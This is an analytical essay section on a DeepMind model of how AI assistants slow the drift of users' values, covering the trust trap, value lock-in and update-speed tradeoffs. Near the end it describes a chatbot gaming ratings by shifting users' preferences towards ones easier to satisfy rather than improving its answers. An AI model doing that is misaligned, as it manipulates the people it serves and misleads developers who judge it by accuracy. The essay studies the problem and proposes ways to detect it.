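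### DeepMind's model of evolving norms

An assistant that is slow to follow its user may also slow the user down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this possibility at Google DeepMind with a mathematical model. Each user has a set of values, V, and a personal assistant with an estimate of them, M. The values that would suit current social conditions best, E, move over time. In the simplest version, these equations apply at every step:

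change in M = λ × (V − M)

change in V = w × (E − V) + α × (M − V)

The assistant's estimate is a running average of the user's values with a gain of λ. The user's learning from experience moves V towards E at a rate *w*, but the assistant pulls V back towards its own estimate with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures the assistant's influence on the user. Their simulations add random exploration and influence from other people.

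If E moves at a constant speed, both the user and the assistant end up following it at a fixed distance:

user's lag = speed × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

assistant's lag = speed × (α + λ + w) / (λ × w)

By default, α and λ are both 0.1, *w* is 0.05, and the speed is 0.002 per step. The user's lag is then 0.002 × 0.2 / 0.005 = 0.08, so the user's values suit the conditions of 40 steps ago. Without the assistant's influence, the user would be only 20 steps behind. The table also shows how long it takes to close half the gap after a sudden change in E, based on the part of the gap that fades most slowly.

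| Setting | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Time to close half of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (α = 0) | 20 steps | 30 steps | 14 steps |
| Default | 40 steps | 50 steps | 32 steps |
| Strong influence (α = 0.5) | 120 steps | 130 steps | 89 steps |
| Strong influence, fast learning (α and λ = 0.5) | 40 steps | 42 steps | 28 steps |

The assistant's distance from its user is speed / λ, however strong its influence is. With the default values, this distance is only 0.02, so the assistant seems well matched to the user even when both have fallen far behind. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, and at this distance they would use it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

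In simulations with 1,000 users, recovery from a sudden change took longer as α rose, and the delay grew sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In one simulation, an extreme change came at step 30 and the run ended at step 150. Users recovered quickly with α at 0.1, but with α at 0.5 they were still far from the new norms at the end and still relying on their assistants.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in, in which people remain stuck with outdated values. But they prove that in the basic model the effect of any sudden change eventually fades, whatever the settings, so lock-in here means slow recovery rather than a permanent state. With α at 0.5, the equations predict that more than a third of the gap would remain when that simulation stopped, and that this remaining gap would close if it kept running.

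Two extensions of the model give more reason to worry. In one, the developer also pulls every assistant towards a fixed set of values. If that pull is as strong as λ, and the other settings stay at their defaults, a user in a stable environment ends up halfway between the values that suit the environment and the developer's, and stays there. In the other extension, social norms partly follow what people already believe:

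speed of norms = outside speed / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ))

Here κ is how quickly institutions respond to public opinion. If κ is 0.05, norms move at half the outside speed when assistants have no influence, a third with the default influence, and a seventh when α is 0.5. Slow assistants can therefore slow the shared change itself, so if a developer measures very little drift, the assistants may be part of the reason.

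The model shows what would follow from its assumptions, but it isn't evidence that assistants have this effect. Nobody has measured α, and a step doesn't correspond to any particular length of time. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, including one by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), where short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. Such experiments show that AI can persuade people to adopt new views, which is different from holding them to their old ones.

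The proposed solution is for the assistant to reduce its influence and learn faster when the user is far from E. If it only reduces its influence, its outdated estimate can pull the user back later. However, no real system can observe E. A system could use repeated prediction errors as a substitute, as PEARL does, but those measure the distance between the assistant and the user, which stays small in a trust trap.

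### The case for deliberate slowness

The lock-in warning also assumes that moving towards E is always good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, for example if social pressure is eroding support for human rights. An assistant that holds people to their earlier values could protect those rights, but the model can't distinguish that case from harmful stagnation.

Updating the shared estimate slowly also protects it against brief enthusiasms and organised campaigns. Suppose an event makes everyone rate short answers half a star higher for one week. The shared estimate rises by 0.23 stars with a gain of 8.6%, but by only 0.03 with a gain of 0.9%.

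However, a large product can have enough data to adapt quickly. The gain depends on the ratio of drift to noise, so increasing the number of new users from 100 to 10,000 a day has the same effect as raising the drift variance a hundredfold. With 10,000 new users a day, the system would absorb half of a shift in 8 days, even at the lower drift variance. Errors that affect everyone on the same day limit how quickly it can adapt. If daily moods common to all users had a variance of 0.001, absorbing half of a shift would take 23 days with 10,000 new users a day and 22 days with an unlimited number.

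A company with millions of users that still updates its shared model slowly is therefore mostly making a choice about risk. Slow updates make sense for behaviour where a mistaken change could do serious harm, such as how the model responds to a user who describes risky plans. They make much less sense for the length or layout of answers, where a mistake is easy to reverse and a delay annoys people every day. With a separate gain for each behaviour, the company would not have to choose one speed for everything.

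### When the system causes the change

The strongest argument against slowness is that people may adapt to a system that hasn't adapted to them. DeepMind's equations show this if the only influence on a user is the assistant, so that *w* is zero. Suppose the assistant overestimates how much a user likes short answers by one star. The assistant learns from the user while the user gets used to short answers, and they meet at a point where the user has moved by

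α / (α + λ)

When both rates are 0.1, the user ends up liking short answers half a star more. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, with λ at 0.01, the shift in the user's preference makes up 91% of the total change. The assistant's predictions become accurate in both cases, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the system had learned what people already wanted.

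Training can give a model an incentive to cause such changes. Tomašev and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2022), who analysed how a recommender system can gain from shifting people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A chatbot trained on ratings over several months could, in principle, score better by making users less demanding than by improving its answers.

Comparing returning users with newcomers can help show whether a chatbot has changed its users' preferences. If long-term users increasingly prefer the chatbot's usual style and new users don't, the chatbot has probably caused the change. But if people who prefer that style are more likely to stay, the same pattern will appear without anyone's preferences changing.

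A randomized comparison avoids this problem. The developer can keep giving a random group of users a different style for several months, then show both groups the same answers and compare how their ratings have changed. With 1,000 users in each group, each giving ten ratings before and ten after, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 0.02 stars, so an effect of 0.1 stars would be easy to detect. The comparison should include everyone invited to give ratings at the end, even people who have stopped using the product. Otherwise it will again favour whichever style made dissatisfied users leave. It would still miss changes that spread from one group to the other, for instance if colleagues exchange emails written in the chatbot's usual style until both groups come to expect it.
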